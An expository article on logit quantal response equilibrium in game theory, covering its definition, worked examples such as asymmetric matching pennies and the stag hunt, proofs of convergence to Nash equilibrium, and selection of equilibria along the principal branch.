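# Logit quantal response equilibrium: selection among Nash equilibria, convergence, and computation in extensive-form games

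## Logit choice, equilibrium and the two ways to describe a game

Logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE) is a game theory concept for players who choose well but not perfectly. Each player picks better strategies more often than worse ones, gives every strategy some chance of being played, and correctly anticipates how often the others will make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) as a statistical counterpart to Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept, in which nobody makes mistakes. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 they choose every strategy with equal probability, and as λ grows their play approaches Nash equilibrium.

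Experimental economists fit the model to the choices people make in the laboratory. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and a continuous curve of logit QRE, starting from random play, leads to one of them. *Quantal response equilibria*, a tutorial for the open-source game theory package Gambit, shows how to compute a Nash equilibrium by following that curve.

### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

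*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives each player a finite list of pure strategies and assigns every player a payoff for each combination of the players' strategies. A table of those payoffs is the game's normal form. The table below shows an asymmetric version of matching pennies that Jack Ochs tested in the laboratory and McKelvey and Palfrey later analysed. The row player chooses up (U) or down (D), the column player chooses left (L) or right (R), and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

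| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If column plays L with probability q, row earns 4q on average from U and 1 − q from D. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium, because from (U, L) column would switch to R, then row to D, column back to L and row back to U. The equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and players mix only between strategies that earn them the same on average. Row is indifferent when 4q = 1 − q, so q = 1/5. Column is indifferent when row plays U with probability 1/2. Each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs.

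Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and many have more. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss a game in which two people choose high or low effort and the lower of the two efforts determines what both receive. With one set of their numbers, each player earns 1.2 if both choose high effort and 0.6 if both choose low. If only one chooses high effort, that player earns 0.2 and the other earns 0.6. Both choosing high effort is an equilibrium, because switching to low effort alone lowers a player's payoff by 0.6. Both choosing low effort is also an equilibrium, because switching to high effort alone lowers it by 0.4. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses high effort with probability 0.4. Nash's condition requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it cannot rule out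 a bad outcome that both players would have to abandon together.

### Tables and trees

The normal form omits the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. The extensive form includes both by representing the game as a tree of moves. For example, suppose that row may decline to play matching pennies. Row first chooses In or Out. Out ends the game with a payoff of 1 for each player. After In, row chooses U or D, and column then chooses L or R without seeing whether row chose U or D. The payoffs are those in the table above.

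Column moves either after U or after D and cannot tell the two positions apart. They therefore form a single information set, and column's strategy must be the same at both. If column could see row's choice, each position would be its own information set, and column would win every time. Row has two information sets, one for choosing between Out and In and one for choosing between U and D. Trees can also include chance events, such as the deal of a card (*Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, 2022).

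Any such tree can be converted into a table. In the table, a pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action at each of the player's information sets, even one that the player's own earlier move rules out. Row therefore has four pure strategies.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out, U | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Out, D | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| In, U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| In, D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two Out rows are identical because the row player never gets to choose between U and D after choosing Out. This duplication doesn't matter for Nash equilibrium, but it does for noisy choice. The table can also be very large, since a player with 20 information sets with two actions each has more than a million complete plans.

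In a game tree, players can randomise by drawing a complete plan at the start (a mixed strategy) or by randomising afresh at each information set (a behaviour strategy). If row puts probability 1/2 on the plan "Out, U", 1/3 on "In, U" and 1/6 on "In, D", the observed play has the same distribution as if row entered with probability 1/2 and, once in, picked U with probability 2/3.

This equivalence depends on perfect recall, which means that players remember their own earlier moves and what they knew when they made them. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities over the ways the game can end (Bonanno, *Game Theory*, 2015). Recall would fail in the example if Out also led to the choice between U and D, and row could not tell at that point whether the earlier move had been In or Out. A row player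 who tossed a coin at the start between "In, U" and "Out, D" would always play U after In and D after Out. No behaviour strategy could reproduce this, because row would have to choose U with the same probability after either move.

### The logit rule

A perfectly rational player always picks a strategy that earns 1.00 over one that earns 0.99, just as if the second earned 0, but people choose less consistently. According to Goeree and colleagues, psychologists had long known that people asked to compare two lights or two sounds answer with some randomness when the difference is small. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to its intensity. This ratio rule does not suit payoffs well, because they can be negative and because adding a constant to all of them would change every probability without changing the game strategically.

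Exponentials cure both problems. Under the logit rule, a player chooses strategy a, with expected payoff u(a), with probability

p(a) = exp(λu(a)) / [exp(λu(a)) + exp(λu(b)) + …],

where the denominator has one term for each available strategy. Divide the probabilities of two strategies and the denominator cancels, so the odds of a against b are exp(λ(u(a) − u(b))). Only payoff differences count. At λ = 0 the odds are even whatever the payoffs. If a is better than its one rival by a single unit, the player chooses it 73 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time at λ = 5. At very large λ the rule is close to a best reply, except that it still splits ties evenly.

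The exponent has to be a pure number, so λ has units of inverse payoff. For example, λ = 1 per dollar describes the same behaviour as λ = 0.01 per penny. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little without the payoff scale.

The noise can be modelled as an independent random shock to each strategy's expected payoff, with the player choosing the strategy that has the largest total. The shocks may be private whims or errors, and an observer who cannot see them cannot tell which. If they follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a spread proportional to 1/λ, the player chooses strategy a with probability exactly p(a), as Gao and Pavel (2017) note in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. Other distributions give other rules, such as the probit rule for normally distributed shocks. Some restriction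 is essential, though. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that if the shocks can have any joint distribution, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any normal-form game.

*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason than convenience for using logit. It starts from conditions that a method of predicting play should meet. A strategy with a lower expected payoff should never get more probability than one with a higher payoff, and the players' names should not matter. When people play two unrelated games at once and the payoffs add up, it should be legitimate to predict each game separately. Any method that meets these conditions predicts either only Nash equilibria or only logit QRE with one fixed λ.

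The core of their proof is short. Let o(x) be the odds that a player takes a prize of x when the alternative is nothing, that is, the probability of taking it divided by the probability of passing it up. Suppose that the player faces three such choices at once, with prizes x, y and x + y. Taking the two smaller prizes and passing up the large one earns x + y. So does taking only the large one. Unless the player never makes an inferior choice, the conditions force equal probabilities on equal payoffs. Divide both probabilities by the chance that the player passes up all three prizes, and what remains is

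o(x) · o(y) = o(x + y).

The log-odds of accepting x plus the log-odds of accepting y equal the log-odds of accepting x + y. The only nondecreasing functions with this property are λx with λ ≥ 0, which give the logit rule. Probit fails the condition about unrelated games. But the result also implies that λ is the same in every game, a hypothesis that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected in experiments in 2000.

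### The equilibrium as a fixed point

The logit rule specifies a player's mixed strategy as a response to the others' strategies. In a logit QRE, every player responds by this rule to the strategies the others actually use, so the profile of mixed strategies is a fixed point of the rule. Each player chooses noisily and allows for the noise in everyone else's play.

The set of mixed strategy profiles is closed, bounded and convex, and the logit rule maps it continuously into itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every such map has a fixed point, so every finite game has a logit QRE at every λ.

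A game may have several logit QREs. In the effort game, if the other player works hard with probability p, high effort is worth p − 0.4 more than low effort. A logit QRE therefore satisfies p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(p − 0.4))). At λ = 1 the only solution is about 0.53. At λ = 10 there are three, near 0.02, 0.33 and 0.997, each approximating a different Nash equilibrium. When λ is small enough, a change in beliefs always produces a smaller change in the logit response, so there is only one fixed point. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) derives conditions of this kind for a class of logit models.

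### Expected payoff plus entropy

The logit response is also the exact solution to a slightly different problem. The entropy of a mixed strategy x is H(x) = −Σ x(a) log x(a). It is zero for a player who always does the same thing and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n strategies are equally likely. The logit response is the mixed strategy that maximises

Σ x(a)u(a) + H(x)/λ.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) writes out the proof. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is a single maximum. Its slope becomes infinite as any probability falls to zero, so the maximum gives every strategy some probability. Now maximise subject to the probabilities summing to one, with μ as the multiplier on that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to x(a) to zero gives

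u(a) − (1 + log x(a))/λ − μ = 0,

and hence x(a) = exp(λu(a) − λμ − 1). The part with μ is the same for every strategy, so x(a) is proportional to exp(λu(a)).

A logit QRE is a Nash equilibrium of an altered game in which each player's payoff includes a bonus for unpredictability, equal to 1/λ times the entropy of their strategy. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) defines it this way.

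The formula also implies that a logit player gives up at most (log n)/λ in expected payoff. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) states that the maximum lies between the best available payoff and that payoff plus (log n)/λ. It can't be lower, since the player could always take the best strategy and forgo the bonus, or higher, since the bonus is never more than (log n)/λ.

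### Matching pennies at λ = 1

In matching pennies without the option of staying out, let p be the probability of U and q the probability of L. For row, U is better than D by 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1. For column, L is better than R by 1 − 2p. A logit QRE at λ = 1 solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(5q − 1))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2p))).

Start with both at 1/2. U is then better by 1.5, so row's logit response is p = 0.82. Column replies with q = 0.35, row eases back to 0.68, and further rounds settle at p ≈ 0.722 and q ≈ 0.391. There is no other solution, because row's response rises with q while column's falls with p. (At λ = 2 the same back-and-forth overshoots and never settles. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, warns against the method and recommends following the curve.)

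At this equilibrium, U earns the row player 1.563 and D earns 0.609. The row player's average payoff is 1.298, which is 0.265 less than U earns. This loss can be at most log 2, or 0.693. With the entropy bonus included, the row player scores 1.889, compared with 1.563 for always playing U and 1.779 for playing U and D with equal probability.

Row plays U 72 per cent of the time in this logit equilibrium and 50 per cent of the time in the Nash equilibrium. In the Nash equilibrium, row's large payoff affects only column's strategy. If the 4 is raised to 40, row still plays U half the time, while column reduces the probability of L from 1/5 to 1/41. Column has to remove U's advantage entirely, because otherwise row would always play U and column would always want to play R. Logit players choose the better action more often but not always, so U can keep some advantage in a logit equilibrium.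 The 4 makes U more attractive, so row plays it more often. Column responds by playing R more often, but because column also responds only gradually to payoffs, the shift is too small to remove U's advantage.

This holds at every positive, finite λ. If row played U at most half the time, column would play L at least half the time. U's expected payoff would then exceed the other action's by at least 1.5, so row would play U more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Therefore p is above 1/2. Row plays U that often only if its expected payoff is strictly higher, so q must be above 1/5. If the payoff of 4 were 1 instead, p and q would both equal 1/2 at every λ.

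| λ | Row plays U | Column plays L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Row's play drifts away from the Nash value before coming back to it, so more rationality does not always mean play closer to Nash.

These figures hold only for payoffs in the units of the original table. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents. Ochs had used a different exchange rate for each player, so they multiplied the row player's payoffs by 0.2785 and the column player's by 1.1141. At λ = 1.5, Turocy computes choice probabilities of 0.61 and 0.41 with the converted payoffs, while the original payoffs give 0.73 and 0.33.

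## Proofs that play approaches Nash equilibrium as rationality grows

In matching pennies, the logit QRE at λ = 20 is already close to the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that, in every finite game, if a sequence of logit QREs converges as λ grows without bound, its limit is a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 2).

Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, put the result down to "standard continuity arguments", and the proof is indeed short. Suppose that the limit is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some player gives positive probability in the limit to a strategy a, even though another strategy b earns more, say by 2d. Expected payoffs change continuously with the other players' probabilities. So once λ is large enough, b also earns at least d more than a in the logit QREs themselves, and the logit rule gives

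p(a)/p(b) = exp(−λ(u(b) − u(a))) ≤ exp(−λd).

The right-hand side goes to zero as λ grows, so the probability of a does too. This contradicts the assumption that a has positive probability in the limit.

By Brouwer's theorem, every finite game has a logit QRE at every λ. Mixed strategy profiles form a closed and bounded set, so any sequence of these QREs with λ going to infinity has a convergent subsequence. The game therefore has at least one limit point of logit QREs, which gives another proof of Nash's result that every finite game has an equilibrium.

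### How much a player can still gain

The entropy formulation shows how large λ has to be, which the continuity argument does not. A logit player with n strategies gives up at most (log n)/λ in expected payoff, because the entropy bonus is at most that large. In a logit QRE, each player's payoffs are computed against the strategies the others actually play, so no player can gain more than (log n)/λ by deviating. A logit QRE is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, and *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) uses the same bound to prove that a profile is one.

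In matching pennies at λ = 5, for example, the bound is 0.139, but the row player could gain only 0.039 by switching to U for certain, and the column player only 0.056 by switching to R. To guarantee that nobody can gain more than a cent in a game with payoffs in dollars and two strategies each, λ must be about 69 per dollar. For a player with a million complete plans, λ must be only about 20 times as large for the same guarantee, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of plans.

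Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace the bound with an exact figure. Let x be a player's mixed strategy in a logit QRE. Taking logarithms of the logit rule shows that each strategy's payoff equals log x(a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for all of them. The most a player can gain is therefore

(H(x) + log m)/λ,

where m is the probability of the player's most likely strategy. This is zero when all strategies are equally likely, since the player is then indifferent between them. With two strategies it is never more than about 0.278/λ, a value it reaches when the player chooses the better one 78 per cent of the time. With a thousand strategies the maximum is about 4.42/λ, against 6.91/λ from the simpler bound. So (log n)/λ is somewhat pessimistic, particularly in small games.

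These are bounds on payoffs, and they don't translate directly into bounds on probabilities. At λ = 100, a single player choosing between payoffs of 1.00 and 0.99 takes the worse option 27 per cent of the time, but loses only about 0.0027 on average. A logit QRE can therefore be some distance from any Nash equilibrium even when every player has almost nothing to gain by changing strategy.

### What converges, and to which equilibria

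It is easy to read more into Theorem 2 than McKelvey and Palfrey proved. Three claims tend to run together:

- Every limit point of logit QREs is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every sequence of logit QREs with growing λ converges.
- Every Nash equilibrium is the limit of some such sequence.

Only the claim about limit points holds in every finite game.

A sequence of logit QREs can fail to converge because a game may have several at the same λ. Whenever λ is large, the effort game has one with mostly high effort and another with mostly low effort. A sequence that uses the high-effort solution at λ = 10, 30, 50 and so on, and the low-effort solution at λ = 20, 40, 60 and so on, consists entirely of logit QREs but alternates between high and low effort forever. Following one continuous curve of solutions prevents this switching, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the principal branch converges to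 a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games.

If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, every sequence converges to it, because no other limit point is possible. The game may still have several logit QREs at finite λ. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations* shows this even for versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better choice. Suppose that both players earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 2.01 and a lone cooperator −0.01. At λ = 10 there are three logit QREs. In one, both players cooperate 16 per cent of the time. In the other two, one player cooperates 45 per cent of the time and the other only 1 per cent. When one player cooperates only 1 per cent of the time, the other earns just 0.02 more by defecting than by cooperating, and so often cooperates by mistake. By λ = 1,000, even that small advantage leads both players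 to defect almost always, and only one logit QRE remains.

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating. Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, notes that every strict equilibrium is a limit of logit QREs. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In a small enough neighbourhood of a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium strategy earns more than any alternative by at least some fixed amount d > 0. The logit response to any profile in the neighbourhood therefore gives each alternative a probability of at most exp(−λd). For large λ this response is also in the neighbourhood, so the logit rule maps the neighbourhood into itself and must have a fixed point there, which is a logit QRE. The neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, so these QREs converge to the strict equilibrium as λ grows. Both pure equilibria of the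 effort game are strict, so both are limits.

Equilibria in which a player is indifferent offer no such assurance. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, study a game in which three players each choose one of two options and do better when fewer others choose the same one. If one player settles on each option, the third is indifferent and may mix in any proportion, which gives a continuum of Nash equilibria. Kets and Voorneveld prove that only a few of these are limits of logit QREs: those in which the third player also settles on one option, and those in which the third player mixes evenly. (The equilibrium in which all three players mix evenly is also a limit.)

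A 90–10 mix, for example, cannot persist as λ grows. As long as the third player mixes, each of the two players who have settled would lose by switching, so their mistakes become exponentially rare. The third player's payoffs from the two options differ only because of those mistakes, so the difference is exponentially small. It stays negligible even after multiplication by λ, so the third player's mix approaches 50–50.

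A small change in payoffs can restore the 90–10 mix. If the third player's payoff from one option rises by (log 9)/λ, the odds of choosing that option tend to 9 to 1 as λ grows, while the increase tends to zero. Solan and Solan prove more generally that, for large λ, every Nash equilibrium of a game, including any that logit QRE misses, lies close to a logit QRE of some game with nearly the same payoffs. The required size of λ does not depend on the payoffs.

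### Best replies need not be equally likely

As λ goes to infinity, each player's equilibrium strategy need not converge to a uniform distribution over the best replies. The claim that it does is common, and appears in *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating road traffic. It would be right if the payoffs were fixed, because the logit rule splits exact ties evenly. In equilibrium, however, the payoffs change with λ, and two strategies that tie in the limit generally don't tie at finite λ.

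Matching pennies is a simple counterexample. In its Nash equilibrium, L and R are both best replies for the column player, but column plays L only one time in five. If column played L half the time, U would be much better than D for the row player, and the profile would not be a Nash equilibrium.

Because the log-odds equal λ times the payoff difference, column's odds can settle at 4 to 1 in favour of R only if the payoff advantage of R shrinks at exactly the rate at which λ grows. It does:

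| λ | Payoff advantage of R over L | Advantage times λ | Column plays L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.44 | 0.391 |
| 5 | 0.252 | 1.26 | 0.221 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 1.38 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 1.39 | 0.200 |

The figures in the third column approach log 4, which is about 1.386. The advantage of R over L is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that row plays U, so 2p − 1 is roughly 1.386/λ. Hence

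p ≈ 1/2 + 0.69/λ.

At λ = 20 this approximation gives 0.535, and the true value is 0.534. The row player must favour U just enough to keep column's odds at 4 to 1. Column's probability approaches its Nash value much faster, with an error of about 0.55/λ².

This is also why play approaches a mixed equilibrium slowly. In the effort game at λ = 10, the high-effort solution is within 0.003 of its limit, because the probability of a mistake near a strict equilibrium falls exponentially as λ grows. The solution that approximates the mixed equilibrium is at 0.33, still 0.07 below its limit of 0.4.

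### A limit can keep a weakly dominated strategy

A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. D is weakly dominated in the following game.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

U earns the row player 1 whatever the column player does. D also earns 1 against L, but 0 against R. The column player earns 1 from L and 0 from R, whatever the row player does. It seems obvious that the row player should play U, since it never earns less than D and earns more against R.

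Column's choice doesn't depend on row's, so column plays R with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)). This is also the expected advantage of U over D, because U does better only when column plays R. Row therefore plays U with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ/(1 + exp(λ)))).

At λ = 0, row plays U with probability p = 1/2. As λ grows, row responds more strongly to the advantage of U, but column makes fewer of the mistakes that give U its advantage. The first effect is larger until λ reaches about 1.3, where p peaks at about 0.57. After that, the advantage shrinks proportionally faster than λ grows, and p falls to 0.508 at λ = 5 and to within 0.0002 of 1/2 at λ = 10. In the limit, column always plays L and row plays the weakly dominated strategy half the time.

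This is a Nash equilibrium, as Theorem 2 requires, since row earns the same from U and D when column always plays L. If D lost 1,000 against R instead of earning 0, p would rise much closer to 1 at moderate λ but would still converge to 1/2, because the probability that column mistakenly plays R shrinks exponentially as λ grows. Every other mix of U and D also forms a Nash equilibrium with L, but none of those equilibria is a limit of logit QREs.

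Reinhard Selten's notion of perfection rules out this kind of equilibrium. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines a normal-form perfect equilibrium as a limit of strategy profiles as a positive number ε goes to zero. Each profile gives every strategy positive probability, but gives at most ε to any strategy that earns less than another against that same profile. The equilibrium therefore survives when players might make any mistake but make each one only rarely.

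In the example, column plays R with positive probability in any such profile, so D is strictly worse than U and can have probability at most ε, however small the payoff difference. The only normal-form perfect equilibrium is therefore U and L. The logit QREs also give every strategy positive probability and make D less likely than U, but they don't make D rare. The logit rule penalises an inferior strategy in proportion to the payoff difference, which here vanishes too quickly for the penalty to matter.

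Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* reports that many game theorists consider it irrational to choose a weakly dominated strategy. The logit limit therefore has a real defect as a way of selecting equilibria for rational players. Hou and colleagues use a modified logit equilibrium that restores perfection by adding mistakes that vanish more slowly. The objection has less force against a theory of how people behave, because a player who almost never sees R has little chance to learn that D is a mistake. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) cites work from the early 1990s in which simple, intuitive rules for adjusting strategies also lead to weakly dominated behaviour.

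The example can also be read naturally as a game tree. Column moves first, and L ends the game. If column plays R, row chooses between U, which pays 1, and D, which pays 0. The logit rule applied to complete plans discounts U's one-unit advantage by the small chance that row gets to choose. If noise instead enters separately at each move, row almost always plays U at high λ. The limits of that version are sequential equilibria, a refinement of Nash equilibrium designed for game trees.

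### Why there is only one equilibrium when λ is small

At λ = 0 everybody randomises evenly, whatever the others do, so there is exactly one logit QRE. A short calculation in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) helps to show how far this uniqueness extends. Suppose that a game has two logit QREs at the same λ, in which a given player uses the mixed strategies x and y. Write u(a) for the payoff of strategy a in the first equilibrium and v(a) for its payoff in the second. Taking logarithms of the logit rule in each equilibrium and subtracting gives

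log x(a) − log y(a) = λ(u(a) − v(a)) + c,

where c is the same for all of the player's strategies. Now multiply both sides by x(a) − y(a) and add up over strategies. The constant drops out, because x and y both sum to one, and what remains is

Σ (x(a) − y(a))(log x(a) − log y(a)) = λ Σ (x(a) − y(a))(u(a) − v(a)).

The left-hand side is never negative, because the logarithm is increasing, and it is zero only if x and y are the same. In a two-player zero-sum game, summing this equation over both players leaves only sums of the two players' payoffs at the same strategy profile on the right-hand side, and these are all zero. The left-hand side must be zero as well, so the two equilibria coincide. Two-player zero-sum games therefore have a unique logit QRE at every λ.

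In other games the right-hand side can be positive, but λ limits its size. Let D₁ be the total absolute difference between player 1's probabilities in the two equilibria, and D₂ the same for player 2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the left-hand side is at least D₁² + D₂². Let δ be the most any one strategy's payoff can change when the opponent switches strategy. The right-hand side is then at most λδD₁D₂, and so at most λδ(D₁² + D₂²)/2. If λ is below 2/δ, both bounds can hold only when D₁ and D₂ are zero.

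That threshold is the best possible for two players in general. If both players earn 1 when they choose the same option out of two and 0 otherwise, δ is 1. Choosing each option with probability 1/2 is then the only logit QRE up to λ = 2, and beyond that there are three. But the threshold can be much lower than necessary for a particular game. In the effort game, δ is also 1, but the second and third logit QREs appear only at about λ = 6.9.

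Hussain and colleagues give a uniqueness condition for games on networks, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate interactions with neighbours. The logit QRE is unique if λ is below 1/(δk) for every player, where k is that player's number of neighbours and δ is the most that one neighbour's change of strategy can alter the payoff of any of the player's strategies. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of players, so uniqueness is guaranteed over the same range of λ in a ring of a thousand players, each with two neighbours, as in a ring of ten.

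Every finite game has a positive threshold of this kind. Below it, the logit QREs form a single curve that starts from uniform random play and is the beginning of the principal branch.

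## Proofs about which Nash equilibrium is selected

At higher λ a game may have several logit QREs, and the limit theorem doesn't provide a way to choose among them. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed following the principal branch and predicting the Nash equilibrium at its end, called the limiting equilibrium. In the best-known coordination game, this method selects the safe equilibrium, even though both players would earn more in the other one.

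### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other also chooses stag, and 0 otherwise. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. The game has two strict Nash equilibria, one in which both choose stag and one in which both choose hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunter chooses hare with probability 1/4.

Let p be the probability of hare. Hare then earns 3 − 4(1 − p) = 4p − 1 more than stag. Both hunters must use the same p in a logit QRE: if one chose hare more often, the other would have the stronger reason to choose it, and so would choose it more often still. The equilibrium condition is therefore

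ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(4p − 1).

At λ = 0 each hunter chooses stag or hare with equal probability, so the expected payoff from hare is 1 higher than from stag. As λ increases, p therefore rises, to 0.72 at λ = 0.5 and 0.94 at λ = 1, and the principal branch ends with both hunters choosing hare. The branch can't end at stag because it would have to cross p = 1/2 again. At p = 1/2 the left-hand side of the equation is zero and the right-hand side is λ, so the equation holds only when λ = 0.

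The other logit QREs are easiest to find by solving for λ:

λ = ln(p/(1 − p))/(4p − 1).

This is negative between p = 1/4 and p = 1/2, so there are no logit QREs there. Below p = 1/4 it is positive, with a minimum of about 3.59 at p ≈ 0.075. A second curve of logit QREs therefore appears at λ ≈ 3.59 and contains two of them for every larger λ. At λ = 4, for example, they are at p ≈ 0.028 and p ≈ 0.133. One end of the curve approaches the stag equilibrium and the other approaches the mixed one, with λ going to infinity at both ends.

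### Why the solutions form curves

A logit QRE solves as many equations as there are free probabilities, and λ is one more unknown, so the solutions form smooth curves unless the equations are degenerate at some solution. McKelvey and Palfrey used Sard's theorem to show that such degeneracy occurs only for a negligible set of payoffs. A smooth curve either has two ends or closes on itself. The principal branch starts at λ = 0, where there is only one logit QRE, so its other end cannot also be there. It cannot end at a positive, finite λ either, so it must continue to infinite λ, where its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

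*Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extends the result from logit to other response functions, such as probit. The function must be twice continuously differentiable, give better strategies more probability, and make the odds of a worse strategy against a better one go to zero as λ grows.

The exceptions to "almost all games" include games that economists often use. If two players each earn 1 for choosing different options and 0 otherwise, the curve splits into three at λ = 2, with one branch leading to each of the game's Nash equilibria. *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) points out that such splits leave the selection undefined for a quarter of all symmetric two-by-two games. Allowing only profiles in which both players use the same strategy makes the selection well defined for almost all symmetric games, and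 in the game above it selects the equilibrium in which both players mix evenly.

### Turning points

Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that the number of logit QREs is odd at almost every λ. They infer that every curve other than the principal branch joins two Nash equilibria, and so must turn at least once. This is true in the stag hunt, but a curve can also be a closed loop that never reaches a Nash equilibrium.

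A slight change to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma provides an example. Let a lone defector earn 2.06 as the row player and 2.05 as the column player, and a lone cooperator −0.06 as row and −0.05 as column. Row's gain from defecting is then 0.06 plus column's probability of cooperating, and column's gain is 0.05 plus row's probability of cooperating. If the two cooperated equally often, row would have more to gain from defecting, so their probabilities of cooperating cannot be equal in a logit QRE at positive λ. Column cooperates more often at the start of the principal branch, and because the probabilities change continuously and are never equal again, column does so along the whole branch. Yet at λ = 20 there is also a logit QRE in which row cooperates 21 per cent of the time and column only 0.5 per cent, so it must belong to another curve. That curve cannot extend to infinite λ, because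 only one logit QRE remains once λ is large, so it must close on itself.

The principal branch can turn too. Keep column's payoffs, but let row earn 2.24 as a lone defector and −0.04 as a lone cooperator. Row now gains more than column does by defecting against a cooperator, and less by defecting against a defector. The principal branch then runs as follows:

| Point on the branch | λ | Row cooperates | Column cooperates |
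|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| λ rising | 20 | 0.1% | 27% |
| First turning point | 55 | 0.7% | 4% |
| λ falling | 20 | 8% | 7% |
| Second turning point | 8.2 | 27% | 7% |
| λ rising | 20 | 31% | 0.1% |
| End | ∞ | 0% | 0% |

All three logit QREs at λ = 20 are on the same curve. An algorithm that raises λ in small steps will stop following this curve at λ = 55, so numerical path-following methods measure progress along the curve instead of by λ.

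Real players whose λ rose gradually could not follow the curve back to lower λ either. Just past λ = 55, their play would have to jump to a point where the row player cooperates about 10 per cent of the time and the column player almost never does. If λ then fell, play could stay on the new part of the curve until λ reached 8.2. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes such jumps in two-by-two games where each player has a separate λ.

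*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (Harris, McCallum and Harré, 2023) shows that two-player, two-strategy games have no singularities more complicated than folds and cusps. A fold is a turning point, where two logit QREs meet and disappear. At a cusp, two folds merge as the payoffs or λ vary. The paper also identifies the pattern behind the Prisoner's Dilemma examples, a "pleated loop" in which the curve of a symmetric game splits at one λ and rejoins at a higher one. The small asymmetries above break this pattern apart, and their form determines whether the pieces become a separate loop or a detour in the principal branch.

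### Risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium like hare in the stag hunt risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is the better reply to an opponent who plays each strategy with probability 1/2. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, stated that in all two-by-two games the principal branch converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever better strategies get more probability. The stag hunt argument proves this for symmetric games, because it doesn't use the exponential form. At p = 1/2 hare is strictly better, so any response function that gives better strategies more probability must play hare with probability above 1/2, and the branch cannot cross p = 1/2.

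The same equilibrium can emerge without a second curve. In *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), players observe the choices of k people and respond by the logit rule to that sample. If each hunter sees just one other person's choice, p must satisfy

p/(1 − p) = (1 + exp(3λ))/(1 + exp(λ)),

which has exactly one solution at every λ. It is 0.85 at λ = 1 and 0.98 at λ = 2, and approaches 1. For larger samples the paper gives conditions under which the equilibrium remains unique and converges to the risk-dominant one.

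Turocy compares the logit path with Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, in which players start with a prior, a shared belief about how each of them will play. As t goes from 0 to 1, each player gives a best reply to a mix of the prior, with probability 1 − t, and the opponent's actual strategy, with probability t. With an even prior in the stag hunt, both hunters choose hare at t = 0 and never have a reason to change. In both methods, players begin by responding to random play and end at a Nash equilibrium, but the tracing procedure uses exact best replies throughout.

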